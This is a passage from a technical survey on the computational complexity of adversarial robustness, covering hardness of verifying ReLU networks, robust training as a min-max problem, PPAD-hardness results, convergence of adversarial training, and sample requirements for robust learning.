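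Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out that the discretisation was faulty and repaired it. They also filled a gap in the other half of the proof, which shows that the problem is in NP. An adversarial example is a short proof only if it can be written in polynomially many digits, and Katz and colleagues had not shown this for real-valued inputs. Sälzer and Lange instead start by guessing which ReLU units are on. Once that pattern is fixed, the network is an affine map, and solving a linear program either finds a suitable input of bounded length or shows that none exists for that pattern. When the number of ReLU units is bounded, an algorithm can try every pattern, so the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

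Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero). A smaller radius does not remove the difficulty. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, showed that verifying a network with one hidden layer is coNP-hard for every set of allowed inputs that contains some small ball. The case of a ball around the origin shows why. If a network has no biases, halving its input halves its output, so a positive output anywhere implies a positive output arbitrarily close to the origin.

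### Approximating the worst case

One kind of approximate answer, the kind adversarial training needs, is an estimate of the largest loss within a fixed radius. In the example, the largest value of z on the cube is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and 0 if it is not. An algorithm that estimated this maximum with an error below 1/2 would solve 3-SAT, so approximating it this closely is as hard as computing it exactly.

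The other is an estimate of the distance to the nearest adversarial example. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) measured this distance in the ℓ₁ norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes to all coordinates. They proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can certify a radius guaranteed to be at most the true distance and at least the true distance divided by (1 − o(1)) ln m. Here m is the number of units in the network, and o(1) is a term that vanishes as m grows. For 10,000 units, ln m is about 9.2, although the theorem concerns growing networks rather than any one size. The proof is a reduction from set cover, the problem of covering a list of items with as few of the available sets as possible, which is hard to approximate within the same factor.

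For inputs on a grid, the network in the example gives an even stronger barrier to approximation in the ℓ∞ norm. If the formula is satisfiable, an adversarial example lies one grid step from the centre, and otherwise none exists at any distance. An algorithm that approximates the distance to the nearest adversarial example within any finite factor could therefore distinguish the two cases. The construction is rather artificial, because the network's output changes from 0 to 1 in a single grid step, and a smoother network might allow good approximation.

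### Networks with few inputs

These proofs use one input per variable, so they leave open whether the problem is easier when d is small, and in one sense it is. Each ReLU unit in the first hidden layer divides the input space along a flat boundary, and units in later layers subdivide the pieces. The network is affine within each resulting piece, so a linear program finds its highest value there. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, used such a partition to verify shallow networks in time polynomial in the number of units, with everything else held fixed. A network with L hidden layers of at most m units each has at most about m^(Ld) pieces.

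For one hidden layer of 100 units, this gives at most 5,051 pieces when d = 2 and at most about 19 trillion when d = 10. When d is 100 or more, all 2¹⁰⁰ on-off patterns can occur.

In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved that listing the pieces is essentially the best possible method if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. This hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP, states that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. It implies that, for a fixed number of layers, the exponent of the running time must grow in proportion to d.

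For one hidden layer, the proof reduces from the problem of deciding whether a graph whose nodes have k colours contains k nodes, one of each colour, that are all joined to one another. The network has k inputs, and each input selects a node of one colour by its code number. ReLU units produce a narrow spike of height 1 at every valid code. Further units produce a spike whenever the sum of two inputs matches an edge of the graph, and the codes are chosen so that no two edges have the same sum. The output reaches k + k(k − 1)/2 if the required nodes exist, and otherwise stays at least 1 below that value everywhere. A verifier whose running time had an exponent that grew more slowly than d would therefore find these groups faster than the hypothesis allows.

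The difficulty of finding the worst perturbation depends on the dimension of the perturbation set, which may be much smaller than that of the image. An adversary who can change every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image chooses 3,072 numbers, while one who can only adjust brightness and contrast chooses two. For a network of fixed depth, an algorithm can find the worst choice of those two numbers in polynomial time.

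Verification is hard even with one input if the network may be deep. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) proved that it is NP-complete for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and four units in each hidden layer. With one unit per layer it takes polynomial time, and the cases of two and three units are open. Their proof encodes a truth assignment in the base-4 digits of one number, with 1 for true and 3 for false. Early layers test whether the input is close to such a number, and later layers read off the digits and evaluate the clauses. Finding the minimum output to within a certain constant is also NP-hard.

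This construction depends on extreme numerical precision. Two codes for assignments of 30 variables can differ by as little as 2 × 4⁻³⁰, or about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is smaller than the spacing between double-precision numbers just below 1. On a real computer, many of these codes would round to the same number. The wider networks in the earlier proofs do not need such precision, so they are better evidence that finite-precision networks can be hard to attack.

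### What attacks and exact verifiers achieve

None of these proofs shows that a typical trained network is hard to attack. The algorithm Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues introduced in the same paper as their hardness proof, is an early example of success despite the worst case. It extends the simplex method for linear programs. It temporarily allows a ReLU unit's output to be inconsistent with its input, corrects these inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a unit into its "on" and "off" cases only when the corrections fail to resolve them. Katz and colleagues applied it to 45 prototype networks for avoiding collisions between unmanned aircraft. Each network had five inputs and 300 ReLU units, which allow 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns (about 2 × 10⁹⁰). Reluplex still proved several properties without splitting most of the units, including that the networks always report "clear of conflict" when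 the other aircraft is far enough away.

Reluplex did not extend easily to images. Weng and colleagues reported that a single query on the aircraft networks could take a few hours, and that Reluplex was infeasible even for a small MNIST classifier. Their algorithms certify a radius that may be smaller than the true one. On small networks it was two to three times smaller, but the algorithms ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex.

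Later exact verifiers often write the problem as a mixed-integer program, with one yes/no variable for each ReLU unit that could be on or off. Marro and Lombardi used one of these, MIPVerify, to measure how far heuristic attacks fall short of the true optimum. They chose about 2,300 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each data set they trained three small architectures in three ways: ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with changes that make verification easier. The networks had about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. For every image they ran seven attacks and kept the nearest adversarial example. Six were published methods, including PGD, and the seventh only added uniform noise.

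| Attack settings | Data set | Average overestimate of the true distance | Images with an error below 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | MNIST | 4.65% | 77.8% |
| Faster | CIFAR-10 | 2.04% | 98.7% |
| Slower | MNIST | 4.09% | 79.8% |
| Slower | CIFAR-10 | 2.21% | 98.4% |

An error of 1/255 is one step in the brightness of an 8-bit image. The errors were also regular. On average, a straight-line fit to the pool's distances explained at least 99% of the variation in the true ones. The faster attacks took about eight hours on a desktop computer. The whole study took about 45,000 core-hours on a cluster, most of them spent on far more demanding computations.

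This is good evidence that the inner problem is much easier on small trained networks than in the worst case, but the averages leave out the 11.95% of MNIST examples and 16.30% of CIFAR-10 examples for which MIPVerify did not find an optimum to the required precision. Attacks may do worst on those examples. The networks also reached only 48% to 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training. And a small average error still matters near the chosen radius. If an attack overestimates the distance to the nearest adversarial example by 4.65%, an image whose nearest adversarial example is 0.096 away would wrongly count as robust at radius 0.1.

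The result does not apply directly to adversarial training, which usually runs one attack for a few steps. Taking the best of seven attacks is much more thorough, but it would make every training step require many times more computation.

By 2025 the leading exact verifiers, such as β-CROWN, combined fast bounds with splitting. They first compute a bound on the output over U(x). If that bound doesn't settle the query, they choose a unit, treat its on and off cases separately, and compute new bounds for each. Running time depends mainly on how many units can switch within U(x), so there is no single limit on network size. These tools can often settle queries on image classifiers with tens of thousands of ReLU units if the radius is small, especially if training has made the network easy to verify. At larger radii they may fail on a much smaller network. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends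 the 2017 algorithm to convolutional networks, still cites the aircraft networks as evidence that its technique could work on real systems.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) gives a hardness result for networks whose parameters include random noise, which is evidence that a little noise does not destroy the hard instances. This may be possible because the formula network's output is either 0 or 1, and small enough changes to the weights cannot close the gap. But a hard network with noise added is still very different from one trained by gradient descent on natural images.

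### Choosing the weights

Robust training has to choose weights for which the attacker's search fails. Marro and Lombardi study this as a yes/no problem about a single input x. Some of the network's parameters, θ, are open and the rest are fixed, and a polynomial-time rule determines whether a setting of θ is valid. The problem is to decide whether some valid θ makes the network give the same answer throughout U(x). Their Theorem 3.7 shows that this is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, so it is among the hardest questions of the form "there exists … such that for all …".

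The proof changes the role of some of the variables. In the formula from before, let a and b be parameters, which may only be 0 or 1, while c remains an input:

- With a = b = 0, the formula reduces to "c AND NOT c". No input makes it true, so the network answers 0 on all of U(x) and is robust.
- With a = 1 or b = 1, the formula is true whatever c is. Any move away from the centre then changes the answer, since the network's extra units force a 0 only at the centre itself.

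Robust parameters therefore exist for this formula. If the second clause were the same as the first, none would exist, because the adversary could satisfy both clauses by making c true, for every choice of a and b.

A valid θ is robust exactly when no setting of the inputs makes the formula true. Finding one means deciding whether some setting of the first group of variables makes the formula false for every setting of the second group. Larry Stockmeyer proved in 1976 that an equivalent problem is complete for its complexity class, and constructing the network translates each instance of it in polynomial time.

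The theorem as printed mistakenly requires a θ such that, if θ is valid, the network is robust. It should require that θ is valid and the network is robust, because any invalid θ meets the printed condition automatically. In the reduction, valid parameters are 0 or 1, so setting one to 2 would always give the answer "yes" and make the problem trivial. The appendix shows that the corrected condition was intended, since the proof that the problem is in Σ₂ᴾ lists validity as a separate requirement and the main hardness argument uses a θ that is both valid and robust. The theorem holds with this correction. The proof for other norms repeats the faulty wording, and the same correction works there.

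The natural way to prove that the answer to the trainer's problem is "yes" is to give a robust θ, but checking that θ is robust is coNP-complete. Even a perfect attack program would not be enough to solve the trainer's problem, because it tests one θ at a time and there may be exponentially many to test.

### What robustness adds to ordinary training

Ordinary training is hard in the worst case, and it is the special case of robust training with radius r = 0. So if the radius is part of the input, every hardness result for ordinary training also applies to robust training.

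The sharpest of these results concern weights that can be any real numbers. They use the class ∃ℝ, which contains the problems that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It includes NP, and most researchers believe it is larger. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) proved that it is ∃ℝ-complete to decide whether some choice of weights brings the training error below a threshold. The networks in the proof had only two layers and linear activations, but unusual patterns of connections. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) noted that the same instances would be easy to train if every unit were connected to every unit of the next layer. It then proved that training is also ∃ℝ-complete for fully connected two-layer ReLU networks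 with two inputs and two outputs. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of such problems, a version in which some weights are given in advance has been known to be ∃ℝ-complete since 1992.

These theorems cannot be ranked directly against Theorem 3.7, because no one has settled how ∃ℝ and Σ₂ᴾ compare. The comparison is simpler when parameters have a fixed number of digits. Ordinary training is then in NP, and robust training moves up to Σ₂ᴾ because it requires checking every perturbation.

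Ordinary training is also hard in the worst case, but gradient descent has still fitted very large networks to their training data. So a stronger worst-case hardness theorem for robust training is not, by itself, a reason to expect gradient methods to fail there.

### How much follows for real training problems

The most serious limit of Theorem 3.7 is that it depends on the validity rule and the fixed weights. In an ordinary network, every weight can be trained. Setting the last layer's weights to zero makes the output constant, so the network is robust at every input, and choosing the right bias makes it correct at x. Robust training on one example is therefore trivial for the networks people normally train, and is nontrivial only when examples have different labels. The theorem covers a single example and requires no accuracy beyond what the validity rule imposes. It leaves open whether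 fitting a fully trainable network robustly to many labelled examples is also Σ₂ᴾ-hard.

Marro and Lombardi also state no result about approximate minimisers, but one follows for their restricted networks. Let the loss be 1 if any allowed perturbation changes the answer, and 0 otherwise. With one example, the robust empirical risk of every θ is 0 or 1, so an approximate minimiser with any ε below 1 is an exact one. If a polynomial-time algorithm could find such a θ, checking whether it is robust would answer the original question. That check is in coNP, so Σ₂ᴾ would lie in coNP, and NP would equal coNP. Relaxing ε therefore does not help for these networks, but this argument also does not apply to ordinary networks, where robust risks can take many values between 0 and 1.

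Marro and Lombardi suggest that the difference between NP and Σ₂ᴾ may explain why attackers so often defeat published defences. As an analogy, they note that the difference shows up in other fields, where solvers for "exists, for all" formulas are much slower in practice than solvers for plain satisfiability. They acknowledge that their theorems concern only the worst case and that restricted models, such as classifiers defined by quadratic polynomials, can be easy.

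The explanation is plausible, but the broken defences are weak evidence for it. Marro and Lombardi themselves list other advantages that the attacker has. The attacker can study the finished model and concentrate on one input, while the defender has to protect many inputs without losing accuracy. Those advantages would remain even if the best robust weights were easy to find.

### Checking each input as it arrives

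A defender can avoid the search for robust weights by testing inputs at prediction time. Marro and Lombardi propose Counter-Attack, which runs an attack on the classifier around every input. If it finds a differently classified point within distance r, it flags the input and passes it to a person or a slower model. Suppose an adversary moves x by at most r to a point x′ that the classifier labels differently. The original x is then within r of x′, so an exact attack starting from x′ will find a point with a different label, and Counter-Attack will flag x′.

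The adversary can still win by moving further, to some larger distance r′. The new point must have the wrong label, and every point within r of it must have the same wrong label, or Counter-Attack will flag it. The adversary must now decide whether there exists a point such that all nearby points meet a condition. Marro and Lombardi prove that this task is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, while the defender's is NP-hard. This reverses the imbalance between attack and defence, at least in the worst case. Marro and Lombardi expect the attack to be easy in practice when r′ is much larger than r.

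Counter-Attack requires an NP-hard computation for every prediction. A classifier that runs in polynomial time cannot offer the same protection, because attacking it is in NP. Counter-Attack also flags unperturbed inputs that lie within r of a decision boundary, so with a fragile network it would flag nearly everything. Replacing the exact attack with a heuristic one makes the method practical. Every flag is still justified by a nearby point with a different label, but an input that passes is no longer guaranteed to be safe.

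## Settling for a local solution of the min-max problem

Finding the best weights is hard in the worst case even for ordinary training, so practitioners settle for a point where the gradient is nearly zero. On a smooth loss, gradient descent reaches such a point in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the accuracy required. A similar guarantee for robust training would be valuable, but it is less obvious what counts as a local solution when one player minimises the loss and the other maximises it.

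### Two kinds of local solution

Let f(θ, z) be the average loss when the parameters are θ and the adversary has chosen z, a list of one perturbed input per training example. Let φ(θ), the robust empirical risk, be the largest value of f(θ, z) over all allowed z. One natural goal is to find an approximate stationary point of φ, meaning a θ at which the gradient of φ has length at most ε.

The other goal is a pair (θ, z) at which neither player can gain much by a small move. In *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) fix a tolerance ε and a distance s, and define an approximate local min-max point as a pair where changing θ alone by at most s cannot lower f by more than ε, and changing z alone by at most s cannot raise f by more than ε.

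These goals can have very different solutions. Take f(θ, z) = (θ − z)², with both variables between 0 and 1. The adversary's best reply is whichever end of the interval is further from θ, so φ(θ) is the larger of θ² and (1 − θ)². The only stationary point of φ is θ = 1/2, where φ is 1/4. With ε = 0.01 and s = 0.05, every pair with θ = z is a local min-max point, because a move of 0.05 by either player changes the loss by only 0.0025. This includes (0, 0), although φ(0) = 1 is the worst possible value. The true solution, θ = 1/2 with z = 0, is not a local min-max point, because lowering θ by 0.05 while z stays at 0 reduces the loss by 0.0475.

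Gradient descent-ascent (GDA) is the simplest algorithm for such problems. At each step it moves θ against the gradient of f and z along it, and returns any variable that leaves its allowed range to the nearest allowed value. If it starts at θ = 0.5 and z = 0.6 in this example, the adversary moves z away from θ, and θ follows at the same speed. z has to stop at 1, and θ catches up with it there, so GDA moves from the best θ to one of the two worst.

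GDA never converges on some other functions. Let f(θ, z) = θz, with both variables between −1 and 1, so that φ(θ) = |θ| and the best θ is 0. From any start except the origin, GDA with small, equal steps for θ and z spirals outwards until it reaches the limits, then circles for ever, with θ swinging between about −1 and 1. If the steps for z are 100 times as long as those for θ, θ swings only about 0.1 either side of 0. Adversarial training favours ascent in z even more, since it takes several ascent steps from a fresh starting point before each descent step.

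Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, argued that a test which holds z fixed is wrong for adversarial training, because the adversary chooses z in response to θ. In one of their examples, f = −θ² + 5θz − z². With z held at 0, the loss is −θ², so any move away from θ = 0 looks like an improvement. But the adversary's best reply to θ is z = 5θ/2, which makes the loss 21θ²/4, so θ = 0 is the best choice. They proposed a definition of local optimality that allows z to respond within a small neighbourhood. They also showed that, when z moves much faster than θ, the stable limit points of GDA are exactly the points that meet this definition, apart from some degenerate cases.

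### PPAD and the 2020 hardness theorem

Whether a local min-max point exists depends on s. Suppose f changes by at most G per unit of distance and its gradient by at most L. If s is below ε/G, every point qualifies. If s is comparable to the size of the whole domain, there may be no such point, and Daskalakis and colleagues proved that deciding whether there is one is NP-hard. In between, when s is below √(2ε/L), a local min-max point always exists. A GDA step is a continuous map from the domain to itself, so by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point, where neither player has a direction of improvement.

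When a solution always exists, asking whether there is one is trivial, so NP-hardness is not the right measure of how hard it is to find. Complexity theorists instead use the class PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou defined in 1994. Its standard problem involves a directed graph with 2ᵏ nodes, where each node has at most one edge in and one edge out, so the graph consists of separate paths and loops. Two short programs compute the next and previous nodes. Given one end of a path, the task is to find another end. One must exist, because every path has two ends, but following the path may take about 2ᵏ steps, and nobody knows a much faster method that works in general. PPAD contains every search problem that reduces to this one. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is among the hardest problems in the class.

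If P equalled NP, every problem in PPAD would have a polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved the converse. PPAD-hardness is therefore somewhat weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness.

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding an approximate local min-max point in this middle range is PPAD-complete, even when L, G, 1/ε and 1/s grow only polynomially with the number of variables. They also proved, without relying on any unproved conjecture, that any algorithm that can only query the value and gradient of f at chosen points needs a number of queries exponential in 1/ε, L, G or the number of variables. For ordinary minimisation of a function with values between −B and B, about BL/ε queries are enough.

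The difference arises because minimisation has a measure of progress. Each improving step lowers the function, so a path of such steps cannot return to its start, and the current value limits how much further the path can go. In a min-max problem, a step that improves one player's objective worsens the other's. On each lap of the θz example, the loss runs through the same values between −1/2 and 1/2, so we cannot tell from them how long the algorithm has been circling.

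### Removing the link between the players

The 2020 theorem does not apply to robust training. Its construction keeps each coordinate of z within a small distance of the matching coordinate of θ, so one player's allowed moves depend on the other's position. In robust training, the set of allowed perturbations U(xᵢ) does not depend on the weights.

The proof depends on this link between the players, as a simpler proof in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) makes clear. Take any function F that assigns a vector to each point, and set f(θ, z) = F(θ)·(θ − z). The gradient of f in z is −F(θ), and the gradient in θ is F(θ) plus a term proportional to θ − z. That term is negligible while the constraint keeps θ and z close together, so GDA pushes both players along −F(θ). GDA stops only where F gives no further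 push, and finding such a point is PPAD-hard even if F is linear. Without the constraint, the problem would be easy for this f, because f is linear in z.

For several years nobody knew whether independent limits made the general problem easier. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* that, for problems that treat the two players symmetrically, finding a solution in which both make the same choice is PPAD-complete. Four sets of results in 2026 then settled most of the question. They concern stationary pairs, where neither player can improve f at a rate above ε. Up to polynomial changes in ε, these are the local min-max points of the middle range.

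- **Independent limits.** Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved that finding a stationary pair is PPAD-hard when every variable ranges freely between 0 and 1, even if 1/ε, L and G are polynomial in the number of variables.
- **Queries.** Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, proved that the number of value and gradient queries must grow exponentially with the number of variables, even when ε shrinks only polynomially. Unlimited computation between queries does not help.
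- **Simple objectives.** The problem remains PPAD-hard when f is a quadratic polynomial with no squared terms and each variable appears in at most three terms, according to Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, independently proved PPAD-completeness for quadratic objectives.
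- **Two variables.** Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, studied the case where θ and z are single numbers. Deterministic algorithms need at least on the order of 1/√ε queries. The problem is also hard for CLS, the smaller class that describes finding stationary points by gradient descent, so an algorithm polynomial in the number of correct digits is unlikely. A grid search still takes time polynomial in 1/ε.

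The proof for independent limits cannot use a constraint that keeps θ near z. Bernasconi and Castiglioni represent each bit of a logic circuit by a group of θ-variables and a matching group of z-variables. The bit is 1 if the groups are far apart and 0 if they are close. The circuit contains loops, and finding consistent values for all its bits is PPAD-hard. Where a gate requires a 1, the objective pushes the groups apart, except at solutions of a second PPAD-hard problem built into the objective. Every stationary pair therefore gives either consistent values for all the bits or a solution to the second problem.

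One obstacle is that each gate also disturbs its own input variables by an amount unknown in advance. The construction therefore makes many copies of each variable and adds a different fixed correction to each copy. The range of corrections grows linearly with the number of copies, while the disturbance grows only logarithmically, so in some copies the correction nearly cancels the disturbance.

In all these many-variable results, ε shrinks as the number of variables grows. Bernasconi and Castiglioni leave open whether the problem stays hard when ε and the other parameters are constants.

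### What carries over to robust training

Independent limits bring the theory much closer to robust training, but none of these theorems proves that adversarial training of an ordinary neural network is hard. The hard objectives are logic circuits, artificial smooth functions or specially arranged polynomials, not the losses of a fully trainable network on labelled examples. The theorems also assume that f is smooth, but the loss of a ReLU network is not smooth.

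A stationary pair may also be the wrong target, as (θ − z)² shows. A stationary point of φ would be more useful, but an elementary argument shows that finding one is NP-hard in general, even when θ is a single number between 0 and 1 and f is linear in it. Let b(z) be the output of the network in the previous section that evaluates a logical formula. Over the adversary's allowed inputs, which lie on a grid, its maximum is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and 0 if it is not. Now set

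f(θ, z) = θ(3b(z) − 1).

If the formula is satisfiable, φ(θ) = 2θ and the only stationary point is θ = 0. Otherwise, φ(θ) = −θ and the only stationary point is θ = 1. Finding the stationary point even roughly would therefore show whether the formula is satisfiable. However, a pair (θ, z) is a local min-max point whenever θ = 1, b is 0 at z, and no neighbouring input raises b. Such a pair is usually easy to find, but it is useless if the formula is satisfiable, because φ(1) = 2 and the minimum of φ is 0.

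The inner maximisation is the only difficult part of this example. Jin and colleagues show that φ can be minimised locally and efficiently given a routine that approximately solves the inner maximisation, so a good enough attack would make it possible to find a stationary point of φ.

### When the inner problem is concave

Such a routine exists when f is concave in z, meaning that its graph in z never curves upwards. Every local maximum is then global, and gradient ascent finds it. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2019), in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, proved that GDA then reaches an approximate stationary point of φ if it uses much shorter steps for θ than for z. Neither player has to wait for the other to finish. The number of gradient evaluations is at most a constant times the following:

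| Inner problem | Exact gradients | Noisy gradients from samples |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly concave | κ²/ε² | κ³/ε⁴ |
| Concave | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε⁸ |

The function f is strongly concave in z if it curves downwards in z by at least a fixed amount μ in every direction, and κ is L/μ. Halving ε multiplies the bound for exact gradients by 4 if f is strongly concave in z and by 64 if it is only concave. More complicated methods with nested loops need only about 1/ε³ evaluations in the concave case.

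In this table ε limits the size of a gradient, not the distance from the lowest attainable loss. A simple gradient test can be too strict where φ has a kink. For example, the slope of |θ| is 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0, so only the exact solution would pass. Lin and colleagues instead measure the gradient of a smoothed version of φ, called the Moreau envelope. If the size of that gradient at θ is at most ε, then φ itself has a slope of at most ε at some point within ε/(2L) of θ.

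They name the training of adversarially robust neural networks as a typical application, but the loss of a neural network is not generally concave in its input. Even for a linear classifier, the logistic loss is convex in z, although the worst corner is easy to find in that case. The penalised Wasserstein objective is concave for smooth networks if the penalty on the adversary's distance is large enough.

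### Danskin's theorem and imperfect attacks

Danskin's theorem, the usual justification for holding the perturbation fixed during a training step, also applies when several perturbations tie for worst. If f is smooth in θ and the set of allowed perturbations is closed and bounded, then the rate of change of φ in any direction of θ is the largest rate of change of f(θ, z*) in that direction among the worst perturbations z* at θ, with each z* held fixed.

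The argument is short when z* is unique. After a small change to θ, φ is at least the new loss at z*, because z* is still allowed. The worst perturbation may now be a different one, but at the old θ its loss was no higher than that of z*, so φ rises by no more than the loss at this new perturbation does. As the change to θ shrinks, the new worst perturbation approaches z*, and the upper and lower bounds on the slope of φ converge to the same value.

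In the counterexample of Latorre and colleagues, the losses 2a + b and −a + b tie at the starting point (0, 0). A gradient step of size t on the first loss moves the parameters to (−2t, −t) and raises the robust loss by t. The second loss is now the larger, and a step on it moves the parameters to (−t, −2t), where the losses are −4t and −t. The robust loss is then t lower than at the start, so training can make progress over many steps even when a single step fails to reduce the robust loss.

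A perturbation that is only a local maximum can harm training more. In the (θ − z)² example with θ = 0.4, the worst perturbation is z = 1, with loss 0.36, and a training step there would raise θ towards 1/2. But an attack that starts below 0.4 reaches the local maximum at z = 0, where the loss is 0.16. The gradient in θ there is 0.8, so a step of size 0.1 lowers θ to 0.32 and raises the robust loss to about 0.46. If the attack always started from the same place, such as z = 0.1, each step would lower θ further until it reached about 0.1.

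Random starting points help here. A start chosen uniformly between 0 and 1 leads to the wrong end 40% of the time, but the average gradient is −0.4, which moves θ in the right direction. This depends on the worst perturbation being easy to reach. If the highest loss were on a narrow peak, random starts would almost never lead to it, and the lower peaks would determine the direction of the average gradient.

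### Convergence proofs that assume a good attack

Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control*, proved convergence for a fast form of adversarial training called YOPO ("You Only Propagate Once"). It saves time by computing the gradient through the later layers once and reusing it for several attack steps. Their proof makes three assumptions:

- The gradients of the loss change at a limited rate as the weights and inputs change. This excludes ReLU networks but allows smooth units such as tanh.
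- The loss is strongly concave in the perturbation throughout the allowed set.
- The random choice of training examples adds only a limited amount of noise to the gradients.

Under these assumptions, the average squared gradient of φ over N training steps is at most a term proportional to 1/√N plus an error from the imperfect attack. A better attack reduces that error, but more training does not. If the attack recomputes every gradient, each extra step multiplies the bound on the error by 1 − μ/L, where L now measures how fast the gradient changes with the perturbation. If μ/L were 0.1, 40 attack steps would reduce the factor in the bound to about 0.013, and 7 steps only to 0.43. Reusing old gradients adds a second error, which grows with the square of the number of reuses. For a fixed computing budget, more attack steps can therefore make the result worse, and experiments by Seidman and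 colleagues support this.

Strong concavity is the most important assumption, and Seidman and colleagues report that an earlier convergence proof from 2019 also relies on it. A strongly concave function has exactly one maximum, but Mądry and colleagues found many separate maxima around the same image, so the proofs do not cover the networks that made adversarial training popular. Where the proofs apply, they guarantee a small gradient but not a low robust loss. Researchers have so far bounded the robust loss by other arguments, mainly for very wide networks.

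## Tasks that are easy to learn but hard to learn robustly

The hardness results so far concern training problems that someone may have constructed to be difficult. A learner usually faces an easier problem, because its examples are random and it may output any classifier that does well on new ones, even one that does not minimise a robust training objective. Robust learning can still be infeasible for tasks on which ordinary learning is trivial.

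### Five possible worlds

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, asked why every known learning method was vulnerable to adversarial examples. They listed four mutually exclusive explanations, and Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, soon added a case that the list had missed. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, present the result as five possible worlds:

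1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Robust classifiers exist, but no computer can evaluate one efficiently. (This is the added case.)
3. An efficient robust classifier exists, but finding one takes too many examples.
4. A modest number of examples is enough to determine an efficient robust classifier, but no efficient algorithm can find it.
5. An efficient algorithm can find a robust classifier from few examples, though researchers may not have discovered it yet.

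Different tasks can be in different worlds. For images, people are the main evidence against the first two worlds, since they recognise objects quickly and small changes rarely fool them. Fawzi and colleagues had shown, however, that if a smooth function turns Gaussian random numbers into images, every classifier has adversarial examples at a distance set by how fast that function can change. Bubeck and colleagues replied that, given how well people do, the function for real images probably changes too fast for the theorem to matter. The remaining explanations are a shortage of data, computing power or ideas.

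### Few examples are enough if time is unlimited

Suppose a learner has a list of N classifiers, one of which has robust risk 0. The learner can discard every classifier that misclassifies some perturbation of a training example. A classifier with robust risk above ε remains after n random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ < e^(−εn), so the probability that any such classifier remains is below N·e^(−εn). For N = 2¹⁰⁰ and ε = 0.01, 7,100 examples bring this bound below 0.2. But a computer that tested a billion classifiers per second would need about 40 trillion years to go through the list.

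Bubeck and colleagues prove a version in which the best classifier may make some errors. If its robust risk is b, minimising the robust empirical risk over the list gives a classifier whose robust risk is within ε of b, using a number of examples proportional to log N × (b + ε)/ε². They extend this to infinite families of tasks by using one representative for all the tasks close to it. If a neural network with m weights and ℓ layers can generate the inputs of each class, log N is roughly mℓ times a logarithmic factor.

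They present this as evidence against the data explanation, and it is good evidence that the number of examples need not grow exponentially. But the bound does not show that existing image collections are large enough, since mℓ is already 100 million for a generator with ten million weights and ten layers.

Robust learning can also need more data than ordinary learning. Bubeck and colleagues cite a task with two Gaussian classes where ordinary learning needs only one example and robust learning needs about √d. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) gives settings where the number needed for robust learning is exponential in d. It also proves that exponentially many examples are enough whenever a robust classifier exists and the inputs are bounded, because the learner can copy the label of the nearest training example. For CIFAR-10 images at the usual radius, that guarantee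 would require more than 10³⁷⁰⁰ examples. These results are consistent with the counting argument, because a task that can assign labels independently to exponentially many regions has a doubly exponential N, which makes log N exponential. For classes of limited VC dimension, however, robustness need not raise the worst-case number of examples by more than a constant factor, according to *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026).

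### A robust signal that averages do not reveal

Worst-case NP-hardness is little help when the data are random, so Bubeck and colleagues instead limited the kind of algorithm they considered. A statistical query (SQ) algorithm chooses a function with values between 0 and 1 and receives the function's average over each class, with a small error, rather than individual examples. Most standard learning methods can work this way, including logistic regression and stochastic gradient descent.

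Their hard task uses pairs of distributions that are far apart but have nearly the same averages. The smallest useful pair is:

- A takes the values −1 and 1, each with probability 1/2.
- B takes the values −√3, 0 and √3, with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6.

A and B both have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, the same as a standard Gaussian, but every value of A is at least √3 − 1 (about 0.73) away from every value of B.

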